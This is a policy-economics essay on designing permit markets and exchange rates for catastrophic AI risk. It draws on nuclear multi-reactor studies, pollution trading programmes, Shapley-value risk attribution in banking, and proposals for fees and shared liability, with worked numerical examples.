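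The most useful comparison for a permit market is between double accidents and all accidents from the same hazard. Double accidents make up about 5 percent or less of one reactor's core damage for each kind of grid failure, 75 percent for earthquakes with ground acceleration of 0.7 to 0.9 times gravity, and 100 percent for the strongest earthquakes.

Suppose the owner protects one reactor in a way that works equally well against single and double accidents. Protection against grid failures would lower the site's accident rate by at least 95 percent of the reduction at that reactor. The figure would be 25 percent for protection against the 0.7 to 0.9 earthquakes, and zero for protection against the strongest, because the other reactor would still fail. The average exchange rate of 0.9 would be wrong for many individual repairs. The trade between developers A and B had the same problem, but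 engineers have estimated its size for actual reactors.

### Why the NRC did not calculate a site total

The site also has two pools of spent fuel and a store for older fuel in dry casks. In a companion paper with the same title, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) say they did not calculate the total risk from all these sources because they lacked some of the necessary estimates and thought the total would provide no new insight. Instead they analysed a strong earthquake that would make both reactors and the pools release radiation at about the same time.

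They put the frequency of this combined accident at about once in 32 million years. A single operating reactor would release radiation about once in 6,000 years. They estimated the harm by adding the doses, which they could do because a second release still does harm after the first. In one version of the accident, people within 50 miles would receive a collective dose of 656,000 person-rem from the reactors and 1.7 million from the pools, or about 2.36 million in total.

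Cooper and colleagues' main estimates describe the plant as it was in 2012. They also report that newer backup equipment and better pump seals reduce a single reactor's release rate from 160 to 100 per million years, a much larger change than the correction for overlap between the reactors. On a site like this one, keeping each reactor's own estimate up to date improves accuracy more than refining the coupling factors.

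US safety goals still apply to each reactor separately. Wishart reports that US rules focus on core damage and large early releases at a single reactor, while regulators in some other countries compare a whole site's risk with their goals. At the NRC conference, Summit said that US guidance still largely treats reactors on a site in "silos" and asked whether several small releases, each within its limit, could add up unnoticed.

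This matters for most nuclear sites, since nearly 80 percent of them have more than one reactor, according to Shahen Poghosyan of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sites with small reactors might run six or twelve from one control room. A goal for each reactor lets a site's total risk grow with the number of reactors, just as a limit on each AI system would let total risk grow with the number of systems. The NRC study shows that engineers can estimate overlap, but American regulators do not use such estimates to cap total risk or to trade risk between reactors.

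### What equal trading cost in the Acid Rain Program

Economists can compare a pollution market with the rules that a government might have used instead. Muller and Mendelsohn's model put the damage from a ton of sulphur dioxide fifty times higher in one county than in another. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, of the Acid Rain Program, used an updated version of that model to estimate what ton-for-ton trading did to public health in 2002. They made two comparisons, with all amounts in 1995 dollars:

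| Alternative to the market | Plants compared | Effect of the market |
|---|---|---|
| The same emission standard for every unit, with the same total emissions | 761 coal-fired generating units | Costs $200 million lower, health damage $170 million lower |
| No trading, so each unit emits only what its own permits allow | All units in the programme | Health damage $2.1 billion higher |

The comparisons give different results because they use different alternatives to trading. The 761 units emitted about 7 million tons of sulphur dioxide, 2 million more than their permits for that year allowed. They covered two thirds of the excess with permits bought from other plants. The sellers were more likely to be in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, while the buyers were in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the pollution. The emission standard in the first comparison allowed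 the same 7 million tons, so it already included most of the effect of those purchases.

The $2.1 billion is equivalent to roughly 400 deaths at the study's value for a life, and was 1.8 percent of the health damage from all the plants in the programme. A fiftyfold difference between two counties therefore did not make the whole market nearly fifty times as harmful. But one-for-one trading still moved pollution towards people, even though every plant held the permits it needed.

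Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the $200 million saving from the $2.1 billion in damage and concluding that trading did more harm than good, because the figures cover different groups of plants. They also regard $200 million as a lower bound on the savings, partly because their calculation leaves out the value of keeping permits for later years.

Earlier studies had predicted annual savings of $784 million and $1.92 billion for this phase of the programme. Part of the difference arises because they assumed a tighter cap than the plants faced in 2002, and a tighter cap leaves more to gain from trading. One of them also assumed that plants would install no more scrubbers, but the number of units with scrubbers rose by half. Even in an industry with familiar technology and good records, economists had difficulty predicting how companies would comply and what it would cost.

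### When damage-based rates do worse

A mistake about costs can make an accurate exchange rate worse than one-for-one trading. In *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*, Fowlie and Muller (2019) studied the NOx Budget Program, the summer market in nitrogen oxides that Deschenes and Weber later examined. Plants traded ton for ton, although a ton did more damage in some places than in others. Fowlie and Muller asked whether exchange rates based on those damages would have improved welfare, meaning the benefits of cleaner air minus its cost.

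Fowlie and Muller found that damage-based exchange rates would have lowered welfare, because cutting emissions cost more than expected. With perfect information, the rates would always have been an improvement. A tax that varied with each plant's damage, however, remained better than a uniform tax even when costs were unexpected. In a 2013 working paper with the same title, they also found that damage-based prices did better than damage-based permit trading in this market.

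Holland and Yates give a small example of how this can happen. A ton from plant 1 does 10 units of damage, and a ton from plant 2 does 12. Without regulation, plant 1 would emit 20 tons. Plant 2 would emit either 15 or 25, with equal probability, and the regulator must set the rules before knowing which. At each plant, the first small cut costs almost nothing, and each further ton costs one unit more to cut than the one before.

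Ideally, each plant would keep cutting until another ton cost as much as the damage it prevented. Plant 1 would cut 10 tons and emit 10. Plant 2 would cut 12 tons and emit 3 when cuts are cheap or 13 when they are expensive, so total emissions would be 13 or 23 tons. But a permit market must use one cap for both cases. In the table, the loss is the average amount by which the combined cost of damage and cuts exceeds the ideal. The rows for taxes extend Holland and Yates's example.

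| Rule | Damage when cuts are cheap | Damage when cuts are expensive | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 136 | 256 | 0 |
| Permits with damage-based rates | 196 | 196 | 7.38 |
| Permits traded one for one | 193 | 203 | 7.25 |
| Permits with the best possible rates | 194 | 199 | 7.06 |
| The same tax of 11 per ton for both plants | 138 | 258 | 1.00 |
| Taxes of 10 and 12 per ton | 136 | 256 | 0 |

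Damage-based rates keep the damage at exactly 196 in both cases, but society would be better off with more damage when cuts are expensive and less when they are cheap. One-for-one trading happens to move damage slightly in the right direction, because plant 2, whose tons do more harm, buys more permits when its costs are high. This small advantage outweighs the benefit of pricing the damage correctly. Most of the loss comes from the fixed cap, which none of these rates can remove.

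The ranking depends on the regulator's goal. Suppose the regulator has promised that damage will never exceed 196. Damage-based rates meet that limit with the permits already issued. Under one-for-one trading, the regulator would have to lower the cap from 18 tons to about 17.4, and the plants would spend about 4 percent more on average than under damage-based rates. This agrees with Rabotyagov and colleagues' result for limits that must hold whatever the costs.

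Fowlie and Muller's finding is therefore a weaker objection to exchange rates for catastrophe permits if the regulator treats the cap as a promise to the public, because that regulator wants the total probability to stay the same when safety work becomes more expensive. The finding matters more for a regulator that would accept a higher probability of catastrophe in return for large savings. Such a regulator might do better to tax catastrophe probability, but it could not guarantee a maximum. In the example, damage under the taxes reaches 256.

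### How much the best rates gain

Holland and Yates also calculated the best rates for a simplified world carbon market covering the industrial sectors of China, Europe, the United States, and South and Southeast Asia. For carbon dioxide, damage-based rates would mean one-for-one trading. Holland and Yates varied the regulator's uncertainty about what each region would emit without controls, and measured how much of the loss the best rates would remove.

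| What the regulator is uncertain about | Share of the loss that the best rates remove |
|---|---|
| All four regions, each with a 10% chance of emissions 20% higher and a 10% chance of 20% lower | 0.13% |
| All four regions, each 50% higher or 50% lower | 4.5% |
| China only, 10% higher or lower | 0.9% |
| China only, 50% higher or lower | 21.7% |

The largest gain is about $2 billion a year, in a market where damage and the cost of cuts total about $315 billion. To achieve it, the regulator would require 0.80 permits for each ton from China and about 1.15 for each ton from the other regions. China could then emit 1.44 tons for each ton that Europe gave up, even though a ton does the same harm wherever it is emitted. China gets the favourable rate because its emissions rise with the permit price.

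The gain is largest when one big participant is much harder to predict than the rest. A market with three to ten frontier developers might well be like this, since one company's safeguards could unexpectedly turn out far more expensive than its rivals'. But the regulator would need to know each company's average cost of safety work and how uncertain that cost is. Holland and Yates suggest estimating these from past behaviour, but caution that past variation may be a poor guide to the future. AI has no past market from which to make these estimates.

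Companies would also have an incentive to influence these estimates. A developer that convinced the regulator that its costs were unpredictable might get a better rate, even if its system was no safer and its risks overlapped just as much with those of other systems.

### Rates for uncertain reductions in water markets

American water law also limits the rates that a regulator can use. Holland and Yates consider sewage plants upstream of an estuary with a pollution limit. The Clean Water Act allows the plants to trade as long as water quality at the estuary stays the same. Rates based on transfer coefficients ensure this. Rates that accounted for uncertain costs might be cheaper on average, but they could change the water quality and so conflict with the Act.

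Water markets also use exchange rates to allow for uncertainty. A sewage plant can measure what leaves its pipe, but nobody can measure exactly how much fertiliser a farmer keeps out of a river by planting a strip of grass along the bank. Regulators may therefore require more than one unit of estimated reduction from the farm for each unit that the sewage plant discharges. At a rate of two to one, a plant that wants to discharge 100 kilograms more a year must pay for grass strips estimated to keep out 200. Even if the strips work only half as well as expected, they offset the extra discharge.

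The kind of uncertainty determines whether an AI regulator should also demand extra permits for improvements that are hard to verify. Suppose A claims to have cut its standalone probability by 0.1 percentage points, and the true cut is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The average is 0.1, and a probability of catastrophe already averages over everything the assessor doesn't know. If B's probability rises by exactly 0.1 points, the trade leaves the assessor's total almost unchanged, even without extra permits.

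The case for extra permits is stronger when developers know more than the assessor. Suppose half of all claimed cuts of 0.1 points are actually 0.05 and half are 0.15, and each developer knows which kind it has made. The safeguards that cut only 0.05 points are probably cheaper, so they may supply most of the permits for sale. If they supply 90 percent, the average true cut is 0.06 points, and buyers would have to give up 1.67 claimed units for each unit of risk they add to keep total risk the same.

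A rate of two to one would protect the public even if every safeguard for sale were of the weaker kind. It would also penalize developers that had done better work, because a true cut of 0.15 points would allow only 0.05 points of new risk. The regulator could reduce this problem by offering a better rate for improvements that outside assessors had tested more thoroughly. That would address doubts about one developer's estimate, but the regulator would still need a separate adjustment for failures that overlap with those of other systems.

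### What can carry over to AI

An AI regulator could copy the NRC's search for shared causes more directly than the rest of this work. Its assessors could list events that might affect several systems at once, such as a faulty update from a common supplier or a flaw in a widely used training method, and then check which developers were exposed to each. They would need access to training data, methods and contracts that rival companies keep secret, but they could do this without anyone having observed a catastrophe.

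Putting numbers on the list would be much harder. Power cuts and earthquakes are common enough for engineers to estimate how often they happen, and plant operators can test pumps and valves. Even so, the NRC team had to choose its coupling factors by judgement. Someone assessing AI systems would have to use judgement for the coupling between systems, the frequency of the shared events, and the chance that each event leads to catastrophe.

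Pollution economists can break their problem into steps and check each one separately, using evidence from instruments and health records. Chan and colleagues modelled how emissions change air quality, how many people breathe the dirtier air, and how many die as a result. The total damage is also often close to the sum of the damage from each plant, whereas the failures of AI systems can overlap.

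Mistakes in the exchange rate would also be harder to discover. Chan and colleagues could find a 1.8 percent increase in health damage because the plants had already emitted millions of tons and the permit records showed who had bought from whom. In the ten-system example, a one-for-one trade raised the annual probability of catastrophe from 5.36 to 5.84 percent. Even if society could recover each time, that would mean about one extra year with a catastrophe in every 200, so nobody could tell from the record that the exchange rate had been wrong.

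The harm from one-for-one trading depends partly on who can reduce emissions or risk most cheaply. Deschenes and Weber found that the responses of coal units in the nitrogen oxides market ranged from a cut of 1,038 tons a month to an increase of 165 tons, and were almost unrelated to the damage per ton. There is no evidence on whether AI would be similar. If the cheapest safety improvements were published fixes for faults that many developers share, companies might earn many of their permits by fixing a shared fault while others still had it, which is when one-for-one trading does the most harm.

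An exchange rate can be inexact and still be better than one-for-one trading. Suppose retiring a system lowers the total by half its standalone probability, so the true rate is 0.5. One-for-one trading then lets a newcomer add 0.5 units too much for each unit given up, and any estimate between 0 and 1 would be closer. If the true rate is 0.9, as for the reactors, one-for-one trading is off by only 0.1, and only an estimate between 0.8 and 1 would improve on it. The NRC's lower coupling factor of 0.2, applied to every failure, would give a rate of 0.8, which is hardly better than treating the two reactors as independent. Rough estimates are worth using only where the overlap is large.

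A rate that is too low wastes money but lowers the total risk, because the newcomer adds less risk than it safely could. Rates above one are more dangerous. If a regulator believes that a new system shares half its risk with existing ones, it may let that system add two units of standalone probability for each unit that an independent system gives up. If there is no overlap, each such trade adds a net unit to the total. The certified estimates could then sum to more than the cap, and the union bound would no longer guarantee that the total stays below it.

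## The exchange rates a catastrophe permit market would need

Suppose a market has four developers, A, B, C and D, with one system each. A, B and C use the same training method, which has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that would make all three systems cause a catastrophe. Each of these systems could also cause a catastrophe through its own faults, with a chance of 1 percent each for A and B and 3 percent for C. D uses another method and has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. All these faults are independent.

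A stays safe only if the shared fault and its own faults are both absent, so its standalone probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99 percent. The total probability is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 7.76 percent,

where the first 0.99 is the chance that the shared fault is absent and the other factors are the chances that A, B, C and D have no faults of their own.

| System | Standalone probability | Contribution | Contribution per point of standalone probability |
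|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.99% | 0.93 points | 0.47 |
| B | 1.99% | 0.93 points | 0.47 |
| C | 3.97% | 2.85 points | 0.72 |
| D | 2.00% | 1.88 points | 0.94 |
| Sum | 9.95% | 6.60 points | |

If A withdraws its system, the total falls by 0.47 points for each point of standalone probability A gives up. The total rises by 0.94 points for each point D adds, so D needs about two of A's points for each point it adds. It needs only 1.3 of C's points, because less of C's risk comes from the shared fault.

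These rates are right only for a developer that withdraws its system completely. If A keeps its system, the points it frees by repairing its own faults are worth as much as D's, but the points it frees by escaping the shared fault on its own are worth nothing.

A single weight for each developer would therefore discourage some useful repairs. In the permit market that Holland and Yates model, each source keeps cutting until the next unit costs its weight times the permit price. Suppose permits cost $3 million each, D's weight is 1 and A's is 0.5. D will spend up to $3 million to remove a hundredth of a point, but A will spend only $1.5 million. A would turn down a $2 million repair to one of its own faults, even though D would pay that much to lower the total by the same amount.

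### Risk that no developer pays for

The four contributions add up to 6.60 points, about 1.2 less than the total. One point of the difference comes from the shared fault, which remains when any one system is withdrawn, as in the ten-system example. The other 0.17 points come from periods when two or more systems fail through their own faults.

If a regulator issued 776 permits to match the total but charged developers only for their contributions, the developers would need just 660. An independent newcomer could use the other 116 and raise the total to about 8.9 percent. The regulator could hold those permits back, but then A, B and C would pay nothing for the fault they share and would have no reason to fix it.

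The regulator can charge for the shared fault either by opening a separate permit account for it or by using a formula that divides the entire total among the systems.

### A separate account for each shared cause

With separate accounts, developers hold permits for faults instead of for whole systems. A, B and C together provide 100 permits for the fault in their shared training method. For their own faults, A needs 100 permits, B 100, C 300 and D 200. The permits add up to 800, so by the union bound the total probability of catastrophe is at most 8 percent. When permits cover whole systems, the bound is 9.95 percent because it counts the shared fault three times.

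Permits for a developer's own faults can trade one for one. If A withdraws and sells its 100 permits to an independent newcomer with a 1 percent risk, the total stays at 7.76 percent. A's third of the shared account passes to B and C, which must then provide 50 permits each instead of 33, so nobody can use those permits for new risk. The same happens if only A escapes the shared fault.

The accounts give a weak incentive to repair the shared fault. Suppose the repair costs 200 million dollars and the 100 permits in the account are worth 300 million. A, B and C would gain by paying for it together, but each would save only 100 million, so none would pay for it alone. One-for-one trading avoids this problem, because A could free 99 permits, worth 297 million dollars, by escaping the fault on its own. But A would gain these permits even if B and C kept the fault and nobody was any safer. A better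 rule would give all 100 permits in the account to whoever removes the fault from every system that has it.

The size of an account can also depend on how many developers use it. Suppose the shared fault still occurs with a probability of 1 percent, but each system that has it causes a catastrophe only half the time, independently of the others. The risk from the fault is then 0.5 percentage points with one developer, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three. The regulator would need a schedule of permits for each number of developers.

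Four systems can form 11 different groups of two or more, and ten systems can form 1,013. Each group could have its own shared fault. Most would not, but the regulator would have to find the ones that do. It would also have to estimate the chance of faults that nobody has identified, since developers would probably repair a fault they knew about.

### Averaging over every order of arrival

The formula, now called the Shapley value, comes from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group produces among its members. Each member receives the average of what it adds when the members join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

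The four systems can arrive in 24 orders. In eight of them, A arrives before B and C, so it introduces the shared fault and adds between 1.95 and 1.99 points to the total. In the other 16, the fault is already there, and A adds between 0.93 and 0.98 points. A adds 1.29 points on average across the 24 orders.

| System | Charge for its contribution | Charge with separate accounts | Shapley value |
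|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| C | 2.85 | 3.33 | 3.24 |
| D | 1.88 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| Sum | 6.60 | 8.00 | 7.76 |

Both remedies divide the shared fault about equally among its three users, so they produce similar charges. The Shapley values also add up exactly to the total, so the regulator does not need a reserve for unassigned risk.

Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, use the Shapley method to divide the risk of a banking crisis among banks. They distinguish how much a bank adds to the risk from how often it takes part in a crisis. In one example, a system has five small banks and five large ones, and the loss that defines a crisis happens when exactly two large banks fail. The small banks never take part, but the Shapley method gives them 34 percent of the risk because the loss at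 the same probability would be half as large without them.

According to Tarashev and colleagues, insurance against losses in a crisis should be based on how much each firm takes part in the crisis, and rules that limit risk should be based on how much each firm adds to it. Under one-for-one trading, AI developers pay for taking part. A's standalone probability of 1.99 percent is how often its system causes a catastrophe, whether or not other systems cause one at the same time.

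Tarashev and colleagues also compared ways of setting banks' capital. When banks differed only in their exposure to a common risk, making every bank contribute equally to the system's risk took less total capital than making every bank equally safe. It also came close to the lowest total possible. This supports charging for shared causes instead of setting the same limit for everyone, though the evidence comes from constructed examples, not real banks.

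However, Shapley values work as exchange rates only if the regulator recalculates them after every trade. When A withdraws, it frees 129 permits, but the other three then need 36 more between them, mostly because B and C divide the shared fault two ways instead of three. That leaves only 93 permits available. If an independent newcomer used all 129, the total would rise to 8.0 percent.

The method also needs an estimate of the total probability for every possible group of systems. Four systems can form 15 groups, and ten can form 1,023. A computer can calculate these probabilities immediately from a list of faults and their probabilities, but a regulator with that list could use separate accounts, which are simpler. The Shapley method has an advantage when assessors disagree about the list, because the charge from a weighted average of two models is the weighted average of their charges.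 If a model with 60 percent of the weight gives A a charge of 1.3 points and another with 40 percent gives it 1.9, A's charge is 1.54 points.

Treating every order as equally likely may be unfair. Garratt, Webber and Willison (2012), in *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk*, point out that if two banks hold the same assets, the one with less capital should fail first. They let the order depend on each bank's assets and capital, and count how often each bank's failure tips the system into crisis. In the AI case, suppose C has far more users than A or B and would be the first to trigger the shared fault 80 percent of the time. C would then provide 80 of the 100 permits for that fault. The total would stay the same, but C would have a stronger reason to repair the fault.

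Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016), in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, prove that, other things being equal, a bank's share of the risk grows faster than its size. In an example from the earlier paper, banks about five times as large as the others each carried about 18 times as much of the risk. This is because only very large losses count in the measure, and large banks are more likely to be involved in those. The same effect would matter for AI if a regulator limited harm in the worst outcomes. If the regulator instead capped the probability of at least one catastrophe, the number of people each system reaches would matter only if it made a catastrophe more likely.

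### Why banks can use fixed charges

Under the Basel rules, the charge for each loan doesn't depend on the bank's other loans, so no recalculation is needed. Gordy (2002), in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, proved that such charges agree with a model of the whole portfolio only when there are very many small loans and a single common factor.

A fixed charge doesn't change when the rest of the portfolio does, which would appeal to AI developers as well as banks. Gordy notes that managers dislike a system in which a profitable loan can become unprofitable overnight only because the bank has made other loans. B and C would complain similarly if their permit requirements rose because A had left the market.

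Every real bank breaks the first condition because it has a limited number of loans of different sizes, but Gordy found a simple correction. In a test with 600 loans, the formula for a perfectly spread portfolio gave a capital requirement of 5.11 percent of lending, while a full simulation gave 5.52. Adding a portfolio-wide charge raised the formula's figure to 5.54. The second condition has no correction as simple. Gordy calls the assumption of a single common factor "empirically untenable", because a downturn in one country or industry can cause a cluster of defaults while the world economy is doing well.

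The four-developer market is much more concentrated than any bank's loan portfolio, since C alone accounts for 40 percent of the summed standalone probabilities. This matters less than it would for a bank, because the cap limits the probability of at least one catastrophe, not the size of a loss. In the logarithmic unit, risks from independent faults add exactly for any number of systems. Separate accounts also deal with several common factors. If C and D relied on the same faulty monitoring service, the regulator could open a second account for them. But each developer's charge would still depend on who else used the same method or supplier, so charges could not stay fixed as they do for loans.

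Gordy thought regulators could tolerate the single-factor assumption for some time, because banks could not yet measure the different common factors in debt markets precisely enough to exploit the error. AI developers could exploit such an error more easily, because they often know better than any assessor how their systems were trained. They could look for combinations of methods whose risk the rates understated.

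### A repair that raises the total

Suppose researchers find a way to remove the shared fault, and A, B and C all adopt it. The total falls from 7.76 to 6.83 percent. The standalone probabilities of A, B and C fall to 1, 1 and 3 percent, so under one-for-one trading their developers can sell 295 permits. If an independent newcomer buys them all, it can release a system with a 2.95 percent risk, and the total rises to 9.58 percent.

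| Rule | New standalone risk that the repair makes room for | Total after an independent newcomer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| One-for-one trading | 2.95 points | 9.58% |
| Exchange rates set before the repair and left unchanged | 1.73 points | 8.44% |
| Separate account for the shared fault | 1.00 point | 7.76% |

The total is still below 9.95 percent, as one-for-one trading was supposed to ensure. But a repair that made everyone safer has led to a higher probability of catastrophe than before. The only error was to credit three developers separately for removing the same fault.

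Exchange rates based on the old contributions only partly solve the problem. They give A about half credit for every point it removes, which is too little when A fixes its own faults and too much when it does its part of a repair that all three make together.

The regulator could instead keep one-for-one trading and cancel 195 of the 295 freed permits. This would have the same effect as a separate account, but only if the regulator had announced the cancellation beforehand. Developers would have less reason to make a repair if they expected to lose an unknown number of permits afterward.

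### What the rulebook would have to measure

The market would need at least five rules, most of which combine something assessors could observe now with a probability nobody can measure.

| Rule | What assessors would need to know | Whether they can measure it now |
|---|---|---|
| Put systems with a common method in one class, with its own account | Which systems use the method, and the chance that it has a catastrophic fault | The first, if developers open their records; not the second |
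| Require extra permits for uncertain estimates | How far estimates tend to be from the truth | For frequent, smaller events, but not for catastrophes |
| Charge entrants for making rivals race | How much less the rivals test, and how much risk this adds | The first in part; not the second |
| Reassess when systems enter, leave or change | What has changed, and the new probabilities | The first; the second only by judgement |
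| Set a ceiling for every system | Each system's standalone probability | Only by judgement |

Classes would have to be based on methods instead of company names. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that sharing a provider did not predict which models would fail together. Two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than two weak models from the same company. The study recommends auditing for correlation across all the models in use.

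Such an audit needs access to several companies' secrets at once. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes AI evaluators that could read every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. They would run in a secure facility and release only probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator. Abaluck wants them to forecast catastrophes, but they could also identify shared methods without revealing them to competitors.

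Like exchange rates, separate accounts reward copying, because another developer can adopt the shared method without adding any permits to the account. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any one model before problems occur. If several simultaneous disasters would be worse than one, the regulator should follow their advice by limiting how many systems may use a method.

The number of extra permits to require for an uncertain estimate would be very hard to set. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and their combined estimates agreed with those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. If D's true risk were ten times its certified estimate, the total would be 24.7 percent instead of 7.76 percent. An error of that size would matter far more than the choice between one-for-one trading and exchange rates.

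The survey also shows how the case for adding probabilities can fail. Even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the experts gave five of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and each of the others more than 5 percent. These figures sum to over 145 percent, so the union bound sets no useful limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe. That chance could be anything from just over 10 percent, if the risks overlap almost completely, to near certainty. If the risks were independent, it would be at least 78 percent.

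*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviewed several cases and concluded that insurers price unfamiliar risks fairly well when they know what they are uncertain about, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly with dangers they had not considered, such as terrorism before 2001 and business losses during pandemic lockdowns. Insurers tend to charge high prices for a new risk at first, although those competing for customers may charge too little. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours a single specialised insurer owned by the developers. Such an insurer could also run the account for a shared method, since its members would have a reason to inspect one another.

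Evaluators could test their accuracy on events that happen more often than catastrophes. Abaluck suggests having them also forecast release dates, benchmark results and security incidents, and comparing their forecasts with those of human forecasters before regulators rely on them. Good results would be reassuring, but would not prove that the evaluators could tell a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from a 0.1 percent chance.

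To set an entry charge, the regulator could require developers to report how long they test each system and how much computing power they use for safety, then compare the figures before and after a newcomer enters. To convert a shorter testing period into permits, it would need to know how much protection the testing had given. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard of a catastrophe. Developers could also relabel their computing use, since safety research can be hard to tell apart from work that makes models more capable.

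Risk has to be reassessed whenever a developer enters, leaves or changes its method, because each of these can alter the charges for other developers. A new estimate is useful only if developers can act on it. Suppose a reassessment finds that C's risk is twice what its permits cover, and nobody has permits to sell. In the scenario Gan models, a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research takes 2.9 months to halve its hazard, and would take about twice as long if that research were half as productive. The rules would have to specify whether C could keep its system running in the meantime.

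The permits should also cover the whole period the public cares about. In Gan's scenario, a lab that stayed at a monthly hazard of 4.92 percent for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, even though the monthly limit looks strict. Gan points out that a budget for the cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly. Permits in the logarithmic unit would set such a budget, because that unit is the cumulative hazard.

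A ceiling on standalone probabilities requires figures that developers have not yet given regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to turn the companies' different thresholds into common numerical limits. For misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it breaks the risk into scenarios, separates out the harm that would happen without AI, and uses benchmark scores to estimate how much AI adds. It measures risk as expected harm, which suits the California and New York laws it cites. Those laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Society could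 survive many disasters of that size, so their harms would add, and permits for them could trade closer to one for one. Exchange rates matter most for catastrophes that can happen only once, and the estimates for those are the weakest.

### Charging a fee instead

A regulator could charge developers for the risk they impose instead of having them trade permits. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain size. The government would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey. The fees would help pay for safety research.

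The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and the method pays most for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. An expert who expects most of the others to be honest then does best by answering honestly. To stop developers from lowering their own fees, the government could leave out a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's fee. Honest answers can still be wrong, however. A regulator could add questions about shared faults, but the answers would still be opinions about events that nobody has observed.

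Trout contrasts this with the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government cover. Those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower them by running its plant more safely. A fee for AI that depended only on computing power would have the same defect.

A fee would prevent the perverse result in the four-developer market. If A, B and C removed the shared fault, they would pay less but have no permits to sell. The total would fall to 6.83 percent and stay there unless a newcomer entered and paid the full fee for its own risk. If the fee were based on standalone probabilities, the three developers would still save too much, because they would stop paying for 2.95 percentage points of risk after a repair that lowered the total by only 0.93. A separate fee for the shared fault would correct this. But a fee wouldn't cap the total, since any number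 of newcomers could enter if they were willing to pay.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes collecting the money after a disaster. If the company responsible could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would cover the rest in proportion to how risky they were. The scheme is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, which step in when a member insurer becomes insolvent. A formula could estimate each company's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue, much as the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses formulas to set what banks pay for deposit insurance. Each company would have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety techniques with them, which A, B and C need to do to repair their common method.

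But the formula would not account for shared causes. Suppose C caused 100 billion dollars of damage through the shared fault and could pay only 40 billion. If the remaining 60 billion were divided according to standalone probabilities, A, B and D would each owe about 20 billion, even though D had never used the method. Liability also works only if courts and solvent companies survive the disaster, so it cannot deter extinction risks as a fee or permit paid for in advance can.

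The right fee may be too high for any company to pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. For a disaster of that size, a fee equal to the expected harm would be 1.6 billion dollars for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk. D, which has a 2 percent risk, would owe 320 billion dollars.
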